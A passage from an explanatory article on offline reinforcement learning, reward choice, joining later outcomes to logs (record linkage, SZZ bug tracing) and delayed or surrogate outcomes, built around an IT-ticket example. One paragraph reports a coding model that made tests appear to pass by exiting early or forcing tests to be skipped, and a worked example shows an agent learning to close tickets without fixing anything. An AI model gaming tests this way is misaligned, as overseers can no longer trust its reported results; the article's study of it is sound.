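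### Correcting the estimates with pessimism

Offline methods correct for this by being pessimistic about actions with little evidence. In conservative Q-learning, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues proposed, each round finds the $Q$ that minimizes

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

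Here $y$ is the regression target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$ from the previous round, and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the policy of the people in the log. The squared term is the ordinary regression. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers whichever estimates are highest. The subtracted term raises the estimates of recorded actions. For actions that are common in the log, the two effects roughly cancel, while the estimates of rare actions are only lowered. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

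For a single decision, setting the slope to zero gives

$$Q(a) = \bar r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(b)}},$$

where $\bar r(a)$ is the action's average reward in the log. The penalty is large when an action has a high estimate but few examples. Take a log with 800 restarts, 198 fixes and two rollbacks to last week's software, both of which happened to last. With $\alpha = 0.01$:

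| Action | Times in the log | Average reward | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 800 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Fix | 198 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Rollback | 2 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The agent now chooses a fix. Its estimate for restarts has risen slightly above their average, which is consistent with the theory. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the estimated value of the *policy* from exceeding its true value, but the estimate for an individual common action can still be too high.

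Too much pessimism is also harmful. In this example, once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.22, the penalty on fixes outweighs their advantage and the agent always restarts, which keeps only 50% of faults away. The developer then gets an agent that is worse than a clone, despite having complete outcome data. According to the theory, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there is more data, but the theory doesn't determine the right value for a particular log.

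Implicit Q-learning, a popular alternative, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in three steps: learn the value of each situation from recorded actions, use those values to learn $Q$, and then clone the recorded actions with more weight on the better ones. The method values a situation using an expectile, a kind of average that gives unequal weight to errors above and below it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines the $\tau$-expectile of a random variable $x$ as the number $m$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x < m)|\,(x - m)^2\big]$.

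With $\tau = 0.5$ this is the ordinary average, 0.58 for the original tickets. It rises to 0.65 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.78 at $\tau = 0.9$, and approaches 0.90, the value of a fix, as $\tau$ approaches 1. So the method can estimate the value of a better policy without evaluating an action that nobody took.

In the tests on D4RL, conservative Q-learning did best where a log mixed good and bad behavior. On a log of a two-legged walking robot that combined data from a random policy and an expert, it scored 91 and cloning scored 0.7. On logs from a single expert, the two were often close. In tasks with a robotic hand, the conservative methods beat cloning on all four logs of human demonstrations, although they scored below 10 on three of them. But on one log that mixed demonstrations with a clone's attempts, cloning scored 57 and the conservative methods scored about 40.

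### When the log already comes from an expert

Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning even when the log records good work. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* They first show that no method can be reliably better than cloning if the log comes from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task. The remaining errors happen in situations that the log doesn't cover, where rewards recorded in other situations don't help.

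The result changes when the log isn't a perfect sample of the best policy. Let $C^*$ be the largest factor by which the best policy visits any situation and action more often than the log does. It is 1 for a perfect expert's log. It is 5 for the tickets, because the best policy always fixes the cause and the log has a fix only 20% of the time. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, the shortfalls from the best policy have the bounds

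$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^* - 1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $H$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible situations, and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. More data shrinks everything except $(C^*-1)H/2$, the cost of copying someone who doesn't always choose the best action.

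Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage in several cases, including when starting conditions change. For example, a robot may begin a task from positions the expert rarely started in. The expert's choices may still be perfect, but the mix of situations in the log no longer matches the mix the robot faces.

Offline reinforcement learning can also beat copying when a task has few critical states, meaning situations where only a few actions are good enough. A robot can cross a wide room by many routes but has to go through a doorway precisely. An agent repairing a database can read the error messages in almost any order but must get the deletion command right. The learner can tell from rewards that most choices hardly matter, so it can quickly find acceptable ones, while a clone is trained to reproduce every arbitrary detail. The proof assumes that the log contains every action in every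 situation at least a minimum number of times, so a log with no mistakes would not qualify.

The most useful case for a developer may be a log with some mistakes. If the log covers the situations that the best policy reaches, the bound for offline reinforcement learning can grow with $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the task length, compared with $H$ for cloning an expert. On long tasks, an imperfect log with rewards can therefore be more useful than a perfect one without them. A company that deletes its failed tickets before training would lose this advantage.

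The experiments partly support the theory. Kumar and colleagues trained a clone and a conservative Q-learning agent on the same expert logs, and then trained the agent again with extra tuning to prevent over- and underfitting. They chose these adjustments using only the log. Some of the success rates were:

| Task | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning, untuned | Conservative Q-learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
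| Maze, usual starts | 53% | 21% | 56% |
| Maze, varied starts | 55% | 19% | 67% |
| Larger maze, usual starts | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Arm opens a drawer and grasps an object | 33% | 23% | 52% |
| Arm closes one drawer, opens another and grasps an object | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Robotic hand opens a door | 86% | 70% | 79% |

The untuned agent beat the clone on only one of the eleven tasks. The tuned agent won eight, lost two and tied one, although several of the wins were small compared with the variation between the three runs. A developer who runs a standard offline algorithm on expert data without tuning it should therefore expect worse results than copying would give.

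The gains from imperfect data were much larger. On the three simulated tasks with a robotic arm, offline reinforcement learning from a log that included failed attempts succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 15% to 33% for copying an expert log of the same size. Every attempt had a correct reward, which a company's ordinary log of its employees' work doesn't include.

### Long tasks, phones and robots

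Later work complicates the claim about long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave offline algorithms up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data on difficult simulated tasks. Many stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. Park and colleagues trace this to the length of the tasks. If the reward comes after 1,000 steps, its effect on the first action's estimated value has to pass through a chain of 1,000 estimates, and an error in any of them can affect all the earlier ones. Methods that shortened the chain, for example by updating over many steps at once, improved much more with additional data. The $\sqrt{H}$ result leaves out the errors that a neural network makes in each estimate, so it is consistent with long tasks being hard in practice.

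Agents built on language models also have far too many possible actions to evaluate them all. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) handles this for agents that operate Android phones. A large model proposes several actions for a recorded screen, a small network trained by Q-learning ranks them, and the agent learns to imitate the highest-ranked one. This improved on the best earlier method by 21%.

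Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a related approach for $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a robot model it presented in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections that people made during those attempts. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing. The company used these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, trained the model on all the labeled actions, and then prompted it to choose the better kind when controlling the robot. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot gathered new data between rounds of training, so the gains don't come from a fixed log alone. A person can also see the result of these tasks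 when the attempt ends, so the immediate result is almost the same as the outcome that matters.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

If an agent trained with rewards does better than a clone, it seems natural to credit the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing them. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using the true rewards, zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. These are some of the scores for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on logs of three simulated robots:

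| Log | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, expert | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| Running robot, mediocre policy and expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the mediocre hopper log, the agents trained with wrong rewards scored far above the clone, and even above the agent trained with true rewards. The robot stayed upright and moved forward even when trained with reversed rewards, which penalize both.

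Li and colleagues explain this by how the data was collected. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so the log contains little about what happens afterward, and the robots that stayed up longest also traveled farthest. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything that leads out of the recorded situations. In effect, it solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded situations and actions},$$

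where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the developer supplied. If every reward is zero, only the constraint is left, and the hopper can satisfy it only by not falling. Ordinary cloning doesn't plan ahead in this way. It may choose a recorded action at each step and still end up somewhere that the log doesn't cover.

If this explanation is right, wrong rewards should fail when there are many ways to stay within the log and some are much better than others. This is the case for the running robot, because every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps. Agents trained there with wrong rewards scored about half as much as the agent trained with true ones. The algorithm also matters. With zero rewards on a mediocre walker log, ATAC scored 77 and conservative Q-learning scored 2.

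However, the researchers used the true rewards to choose settings for most of the algorithms. For each log and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. That choice alone can't teach a robot to hop, but a developer with no outcome data couldn't choose settings this way.

A good benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that the outcome labels helped. Li and colleagues recommend also training with wrong rewards to see how much of the score remains. If every reward in the ticket data is set to zero, the conservative formula gives the highest estimate to the most common action, so the agent always restarts. In World B, where restarts are the better choice, this keeps 90% of faults away, the best possible result. A developer who had collected 30-day results in World B would also reach 90% and might credit the new data. Only the run with zeros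 would show that the agent didn't need it. In World A, the same run gives 50%, compared with 90% when the agent uses the true results.

### Logs with few or no rewards

The hopper results suggest that a developer with only a few labeled outcomes may still be able to use the rest of the log. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest way to do this, which is to give every unlabeled step a reward of zero, or the lowest reward possible in the task.

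Suppose the company checks the 30-day result for 100 tickets picked at random and enters zero for the other 900. The average reward falls to about 0.05 for restarts and 0.09 for fixes. Both are far too low, but they are in the right order, so the agent still chooses a fix. If the company instead has results for 400 of the restarts but only 20 of the fixes, the averages become 0.25 and 0.09, and the agent chooses restarts. Entering zeros multiplies each action's average by the fraction of its cases that have labels. For a single decision, this is safe only if those fractions are similar.

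For tasks with many steps, the extra data can still help by showing the learner more situations. Yu and colleagues tested this on the hopper with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones:

| Labeled steps | Unlabeled steps | Labeled only | Zeros added | Zeros added, selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77 | 79 | 82 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77 | 65 | 78 |
| Mediocre | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 |
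| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 |

The last column comes from a method that adds an unlabeled step only if its conservative estimate is high enough. This prevented the losses in the two middle rows.

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where the agent reached nearly expert performance even though the labels came from a random policy and the expert's steps all had a reward of zero. The most likely explanation, which Li and colleagues give for their own results, is that pessimism kept the agent close to a log that was mostly expert data. Pessimism would also keep an agent close to a log full of a confident team's bad habits.

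A more obvious approach is to train a model on the labeled steps and use it to predict the missing rewards. This usually did worse than entering zeros, because the model sometimes predicts a high reward for a bad action and the learner then seeks that action out. Entering zero never overstates the reward. There were exceptions, such as a task where a robot arm closes a door, in which predicted rewards led to 99% success and zeros to 12%.

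If the log has no rewards at all, the developer can try to learn one from examples of good work. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, proposed a method called ORIL. It starts with a small set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_E$ that are known to be good and a large set of unlabeled episodes $\mathcal{D}_U$. A network $R(s)$ learns to tell their situations apart by minimizing

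$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_E}\big[-\log R(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_U}\big[-\log (1 - R(s))\big].$$

The network's output then serves as the reward for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. But the formula trains the network to give a low reward to everything unlabeled, including the successes. ORIL corrects for this by assuming that a certain share of the unlabeled data consists of successes and subtracting the penalty that share would cause.

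In four tasks with a simulated robot arm, ORIL had 161 to 298 demonstrations per task and thousands of unlabeled episodes. It earned 20% to 100% more reward than clones. Żołna and colleagues write that it came close to an agent with the true rewards, but on the block-sliding task it earned 214 and that agent earned 312.

Yan, Schwing and Wang, in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, also score situations by their resemblance to an expert's. Their method then clones the recorded actions instead of using Q-learning, and gives more weight to actions that eventually led to high-scoring situations. Each weight is a sum over the rest of the episode, so it changes little if some steps are missing. In their tests, the method kept working on incomplete logs that made other methods unstable.

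These methods need someone to identify the good examples. Żołna and colleagues used the true rewards to pick their demonstrations, then discarded the rewards. A company without 30-day results would have to pick its examples another way, perhaps by using its most respected engineers' tickets. ORIL also scores situations, not actions. If the demonstrations all end with a closed ticket, then closing the ticket earns the reward whether or not the engineer fixed the cause.

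### Choosing what to maximize

All of this assumes that the reward measures the right thing. The ticket log shows what happens when it doesn't. The table gives the share of faults that stay away for 30 days in World A, for methods that make progressively stronger use of the outcome label:

| Method | Label is same-day closure | Label is the 30-day result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every ticket | 58% | 58% |
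| Copy only the successes | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| Contrast successes with failures | 51% | 73% |
| Maximize the label | 50% | 90% |

An agent that maximizes same-day closure always restarts, which is worse for the company than copying the engineers. A method that optimizes its label more effectively does more harm when the label is wrong, so cloning is safer if the only available label ranks the actions in the wrong order.

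Hospitals have made a similar mistake on a large scale. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that selected patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of poor health. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Of the patients who scored high enough for automatic selection, 17.7% were Black. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 46.5% if the software had treated equally sick patients equally.

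This software made predictions rather than learning a policy, but the hospitals acted on its scores, so the choice of label determined who got help. When the researchers and the developer used data that was already available to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

A learner that can try new actions may find unintended ways to earn the reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned to program by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests. The model learned to make the tests appear to pass by ending the program before they had all run, or by triggering an error that made the testing software skip them.

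An offline learner can't experiment like this, and pessimism discourages actions that the log lacks, but a log of human work may already contain such tricks. Suppose the engineers had closed 10 of the 1,000 tickets without doing anything, instead of restarting the service. All ten count as closed the same day, so doing nothing has a perfect record on that measure. With $\alpha = 0.01$, conservative Q-learning chooses restarts because ten examples of doing nothing are too few. With $\alpha = 0.001$, which would normally be a reasonable choice for a larger log, it learns to close every ticket without touching the service.

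## How are later outcomes joined to old records?

The ticket log has no 30-day results, but the company may hold them elsewhere, for instance in a monitoring system or in the tickets that engineers opened when faults came back. Joining means attaching such results to the recorded actions that may have caused them. The company has to make five decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the outcome. "The fault returned" has to become something the records can show, such as a new ticket about the same service and the same error.
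2. Find an identifier that both sets of records contain, such as a ticket number or, failing that, the name of the service.
3. Set a time window. A ticket opened 12 days later may count as a return, but one opened a year later probably shouldn't.
4. Decide which action gets the credit or blame if several came before the outcome.
5. Turn the result into a filter, a weight or a reward for training.

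### Time windows and credit

Advertisers have made these decisions for years to learn which ads led to sales. *Attribution models for Custom reports*, a help page from the advertising company Criteo, lists several rules that clients can choose from. One credits an ad with any purchase within 30 days of a click, and another only with purchases within 24 hours. A sale 12 days after the click would count under the first rule but not the second.

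A short window misses real effects. If faults return at an even rate over 30 days, restarts would appear to succeed 98.3% of the time in a 24-hour window and fixes 99.7%, a difference that is easy to miss. A long window picks up unrelated events. Suppose an unrelated fault hits the same service within 30 days of one ticket in ten, and the company can't tell it from the original fault returning. Restarts would then appear to succeed 45% of the time instead of 50%, and fixes 81% instead of 90%.

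It is harder to decide which action to credit or blame when several came before an outcome. Suppose one engineer changes a setting on Monday, another restarts the service on Wednesday, and it fails on Friday. The company could blame the last action, blame both, or split the blame between them, and the records don't show which is right. Advertisers commonly credit the last ad clicked, but Criteo found that its bidding software did better with a simple model of how much each ad had contributed.

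The last decision depends on the training method. Success filtering needs a yes or no for each ticket, and offline reinforcement learning needs a reward. Another option is to give each ticket a weight $w_i$. The cloning loss then becomes

$$L_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

which is the same as a filter if every weight is 0 or 1, but also allows values in between. For example, the company could give a ticket a weight of 0.7 if there is a 70% chance that its fault stayed away.

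### Matching records that share no number

Exact linkage joins two records if they contain the same identifier. It works well when an engineer who opens a new ticket enters the number of the old one. If the engineer leaves the field blank, the link is lost, and a mistyped digit may attach the outcome to the wrong ticket.

Probabilistic linkage compares several imperfect clues instead. Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, traces the idea to the geneticist Howard Newcombe, who around 1960 was scoring pairs of records by the odds that they matched. In 1969 Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave the method its mathematical basis. For each field, let $m$ be the probability of the observed agreement or disagreement if two records belong together, and $u$ its probability if they don't. The pair's total weight is

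$$W = \sum_k \log_2 \frac{m_k}{u_k}.$$

Take an old ticket and a newer one that might describe the same fault. Suppose that true pairs name the same service 95% of the time and show the same error message 70% of the time. For unrelated pairs, the figures are 2% and 5%. The company links pairs with a weight above 8, rejects those below 0, and asks a person about the others:

| Same service? | Same message? | Weight | Decision |
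|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9.4 | Link |
| Yes | No | 3.9 | Ask a person |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | Reject |
| No | No | −6.0 | Reject |

This rule rejects 5% of true pairs and links 0.1% of unrelated ones. Fellegi and Sunter prove that, for given rates of these two errors, ranking pairs by $m/u$ leaves the fewest pairs for a person to check.

Even an error rate of 0.1% produces many false links, because nearly all pairs are unrelated. Comparing 1,000 old tickets with 420 repeats gives 420,000 pairs, so the rule would make about 420 false links and 279 true ones. If the tickets cover a year, the 30-day window reduces the false links to about 35, because only about one unrelated pair in twelve falls within it. Fellegi and Sunter also recommend dividing the records into blocks, such as tickets for one service, and comparing only within each block. This saves a lot of computing but misses any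 true pair split between two blocks.

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among true pairs and among unrelated pairs. Tickets are unlikely to meet that condition. Two different faults in one service will often produce the same message, and if 40% of such pairs do, the rule makes eight times as many false links as it would if the fields were independent. The method can, however, give more weight to matches on rare values. An error message that appears in 1% of tickets adds about 6.6 to the weight when two tickets share it, while one that appears in 25% adds only 2.

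Fellegi and Sunter's examples of fields include name, age, sex, marital status and address. Organizations often remove these details to protect people's privacy before sharing data, which can also remove the means of linking their records. Keeping the details puts privacy at risk. Meta had to pause its recording program when staff could access data about one another, and adding later outcomes would have put even more information about each person in one place.

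### What wrong and missing links cost

Suppose the company joins every ticket to a 30-day result, but 20% of tickets receive the result of another ticket picked at random. Those mismatched results have an average success rate of 58%, whatever the engineer did. Restarts then appear to succeed in $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 58 = 51.6\%$ of cases and fixes in $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 58 = 83.6\%$. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. In general, linking a share $\epsilon$ of tickets at random multiplies the gap by $1 - \epsilon$.

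The loss is tolerable, since an agent that maximizes the joined label still always chooses a fix, and one trained on the apparent successes keeps 61.5% of faults from returning instead of 62.4%. The company needs about twice as many tickets to measure the gap with the same relative precision, because the gap is smaller and the random links make the results for fixes more variable.

Missing links are more dangerous, because a ticket looks like a success if the problem returned but nobody linked the later ticket to it. If the join misses 40% of returns after either action, the apparent success rates are 70% for restarts and 94% for fixes. Fixes still rank higher, but that may change if the join misses a larger share of returns after one action than after the other. An engineer who fixes a cause usually describes it, which makes a later ticket easy to match, whereas the only note after a restart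 may be "service down". If the join caught every return after a fix but missed more than 80% of those after a restart, restarts would look better.

### Tracing a bug back to the change that caused it

This kind of join is most developed in software projects, where one system stores every code change, called a commit, and another stores the bug reports. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) linked the two in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, using a method now known as SZZ, after their initials.

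SZZ starts by finding the commit that fixed a reported bug. Programmers often mention the bug's number in the note they write with a commit, but some numbers in these notes refer to other things, as in "Updated copyrights to 2004". SZZ gives each possible link up to two points for the note's wording, such as the word "fixed" or a number written as "bug 53784". It gives up to four more for agreement with the bug report, for instance if the programmer who made the change was the one assigned to the bug. SZZ accepts a link with at least two points for agreement, or at least one point of each kind. These scores serve the same purpose as Fellegi and Sunter's weights, but the researchers chose the points by inspecting examples instead of estimating probabilities. The checks can also catch typing errors, as when a note cited bug 53784 but its text matched the title of bug 53284.

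The method then uses the version archive to find the earlier commit that last touched each line the fix changed or deleted. In the paper's example, a fix changes three lines, last edited on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. A user had reported the bug on 3 April, so only the February commit could have caused it. SZZ discards each of the later two commits unless it was an earlier attempt at a fix or there is separate evidence that it caused another bug.

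Śliwerski and colleagues applied this to two large projects, linking 47% of fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla to a commit. In Eclipse, 24% of bug-fixing changes later needed a fix themselves, compared with 8% of other changes. In Mozilla, the rates were closer, at 45% and 38%. Keeping only bug fixes would therefore be a poor way to select good changes for training an agent on either project.

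### How often SZZ blames the right commit

The last person to edit a line may only have changed its spacing. Later versions of SZZ try to remove such cases. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes several: AG-SZZ ignores blank lines and comments, MA-SZZ ignores merges of separate branches of work, and RA-SZZ ignores reorganizations that don't change the program's behavior. Two others keep only one candidate commit, either the most recent (R-SZZ) or the largest (L-SZZ).

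In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on 79 bug fixes in Java projects. In each case, a programmer had named the commit that caused the bug. They removed that information before the test. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asking it only to find the cause.

| Method | Share of blamed commits that were guilty | Share of guilty commits found |
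|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 28% | 66% |
| R-SZZ | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Code | 77% | 78% |

If a company used the original method to remove harmful commits from a training set, it would discard about 2.6 harmless commits for every harmful one and miss a third of the harmful ones. With Claude Code, it would discard about 0.3 harmless commits for every harmful one. Claude Code averaged 50 seconds and 17 cents per bug, so tracing 10,000 bugs would cost about $1,700.

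Claude Code rarely traced lines. In 80% of runs, it first looked through the commit history, then opened commits that seemed relevant. This method can find a cause that has no lines in common with the fix. For example, a programmer may rename a function and forget to update another file that uses it. The fix then changes only that file, whose history doesn't include the renaming. Kondo and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which more than 13% of bug-causing commits had no files in common with the fix.

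The test's answer key also contained errors. Claude Code disagreed with the key at least once in 22 cases. The researchers reviewed these and found that Claude Code was wrong in six, the key was wrong in seven, and the answer was ambiguous or incomplete in nine. In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit had introduced faulty code that did no harm until a later commit used it differently. Either commit could reasonably be blamed, and advertisers have the same problem when they assign credit. After the researchers corrected or dropped the doubtful cases, Claude Code's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, rose from 0.77 to 0.94. The new score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reviewed only the disagreements, and any wrong answer that Claude Code shared with the key would still count as correct.

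Line tracing can't find the cause of some bugs. For *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 artificial code histories with known causes and ran nine configurations of SZZ tools on them. In 14 of the histories, the fix only adds code, and no configuration named any commit because there was no old line to trace. Artificial histories can't show how common this is in real projects, but many security flaws consist of a missing check, and the repair adds one. A company that relied on these tools would keep the commits that caused such flaws in its training data and label them harmless.

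The bug reports can be wrong too. In *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025), researchers checked 1,477 reports by hand and judged that only 35% described bugs.

Researchers have long used SZZ labels to train models that predict whether a new commit will cause a bug. According to Higo and colleagues, these labels serve as the ground truth, so the models learn to miss what the tools miss. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) instead treats the labels as unreliable. Both kinds of model evaluate code rather than write it. A natural next step would be to train a coding agent on such labels, either by dropping commits that caused bugs or by giving them a low reward, but little published work seems to do this.

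### Outcomes that haven't arrived yet

Even a join that matches every record correctly can miss outcomes if it is done too early. Suppose faults return at an even rate over 30 days, and the company collects its data 10 days after a batch of tickets. Only a third of the returns have happened by then, so restarts appear to have failed in 16.7% of cases and fixes in 3.3%. The gap between them appears to be about 13 percentage points instead of 40. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that the observation period ended before some of the outcomes could appear.

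The simple remedy for old records is to leave out every ticket from the last 30 days, whether or not its fault has already returned. If the company kept the recent tickets whose faults had returned and dropped the rest as undecided, every recent ticket left in the data would be a failure.

Waiting for outcomes is a bigger problem when the system has to keep up with current events. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in one set of advertising data from Criteo, 58.7% of purchases came within a day of the click and the rest were spread over a long period. If training waits 30 days for complete results, the model is a month out of date.

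Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed estimating the delay together with the outcome. A customer who hasn't bought anything may never buy, or may just not have bought yet. In terms of the tickets, let $p$ be the probability that a fault ever returns, and suppose the delay follows an exponential curve with rate $\lambda$. A fault that returns after $d$ days and a ticket that is still quiet after $e$ days have the likelihoods

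$$\text{returned: } p\,\lambda e^{-\lambda d}, \qquad \text{still quiet: } (1 - p) + p\,e^{-\lambda e}.$$

The formula for still-quiet cases adds the probability that the fault is gone for good to the probability that it will return later. Training finds the $p$ and $\lambda$ that make the whole log most likely. The developer then keeps the model of $p$ and discards the model of the delay, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

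If the company already knew that returns arrive evenly over 30 days, it could correct the rates by hand. A ticket that hasn't returned 10 days after a restart still has a 40% chance of returning by day 30, compared with 7% after a fix. Counting each such ticket as 0.40 of a return after a restart, or 0.07 after a fix, restores the true rates of 50% and 10%.

The correction is only as good as the delay it assumes. Over the first 10 days, even a few returns look like the start of a very long exponential curve. If the company fitted Chapelle's model to those 10 days, separately for each action, it would estimate that *every* fault eventually returns, after a fix as well as after a restart. The fitted curves are more accurate at day 30, where they predict returns of 42% and 10%. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) avoids choosing the curve's shape in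 advance, but no method can learn what happens on day 25 from only 10 days of data. It would need at least some older tickets. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui and Fujita (2020) weight each example to make up for the outcomes still to come. They prove that the method converges on the right answer, and it did better than an existing method in both offline and live tests.

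### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

Some outcomes take years, which is too long to wait. One shortcut is to multiply a short-run effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". In the ticket example, multiplying the 10-day gap by three gives the correct 40 points, but only because returns follow the same timetable after both actions.

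Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a more general method that combines several early measures. It uses two datasets. One records the action and the early measures $S$, but not the late outcome $Y$. The other records the early measures and the late outcome, but needn't record the action. Both include background facts $X$ from before the action. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the second dataset leads us to expect:

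$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,\right].$$

The researcher computes this prediction for every case in the first dataset and compares the average prediction between the actions. The two datasets can describe entirely different people, so the method may be usable where privacy rules forbid linking individuals' records.

Suppose the company checks each service's memory use the day after a ticket. In older monitoring data, 95% of services with steady memory ran for 30 days without a fault, compared with 45% of the others. Memory is steady after 10% of restarts and 90% of fixes. After one day, the index therefore correctly predicts a success rate of $0.1 \times 95 + 0.9 \times 45 = 50\%$ for restarts and $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 45 = 90\%$ for fixes.

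This works under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among cases with the same background facts, the choice of action is as good as random.
- *Surrogacy*: for someone who knows the early measures and background facts, the action says nothing more about the late outcome.
- *Comparability*: the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets.

In a World Bank blog post's example of doubtful comparability, researchers test job training in Guatemala but use Mexican records to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Athey and colleagues also prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone. Checking surrogacy requires some cases that have the action, the early measures and the late outcome together.

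Athey and colleagues tried to predict long-term results from early ones in a California job-training program for welfare recipients, where the long-term results were already known. In Riverside, the program randomly assigned 4,405 people to training and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Training raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the long-term results and used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment.

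| Quarters of early data | Effect so far in Riverside | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result. The early effect alone was nearly double that result, because the benefit of the training faded. The index accounted for this because it was based on data from the other places, which showed how much early employment usually lasts.

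The index was badly wrong with only one quarter of data, though, and a researcher without the nine-year results would not have known that six quarters were enough. With six quarters, the surrogacy assumption passed its check. The comparability assumption failed, although the measured difference between the places was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, so most of the method's precision comes from that assumption. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of early measures that have predicted long-term results in past studies, which would give later users some reason to trust a particular set.

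*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn a policy, which is closer to training an agent. After the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

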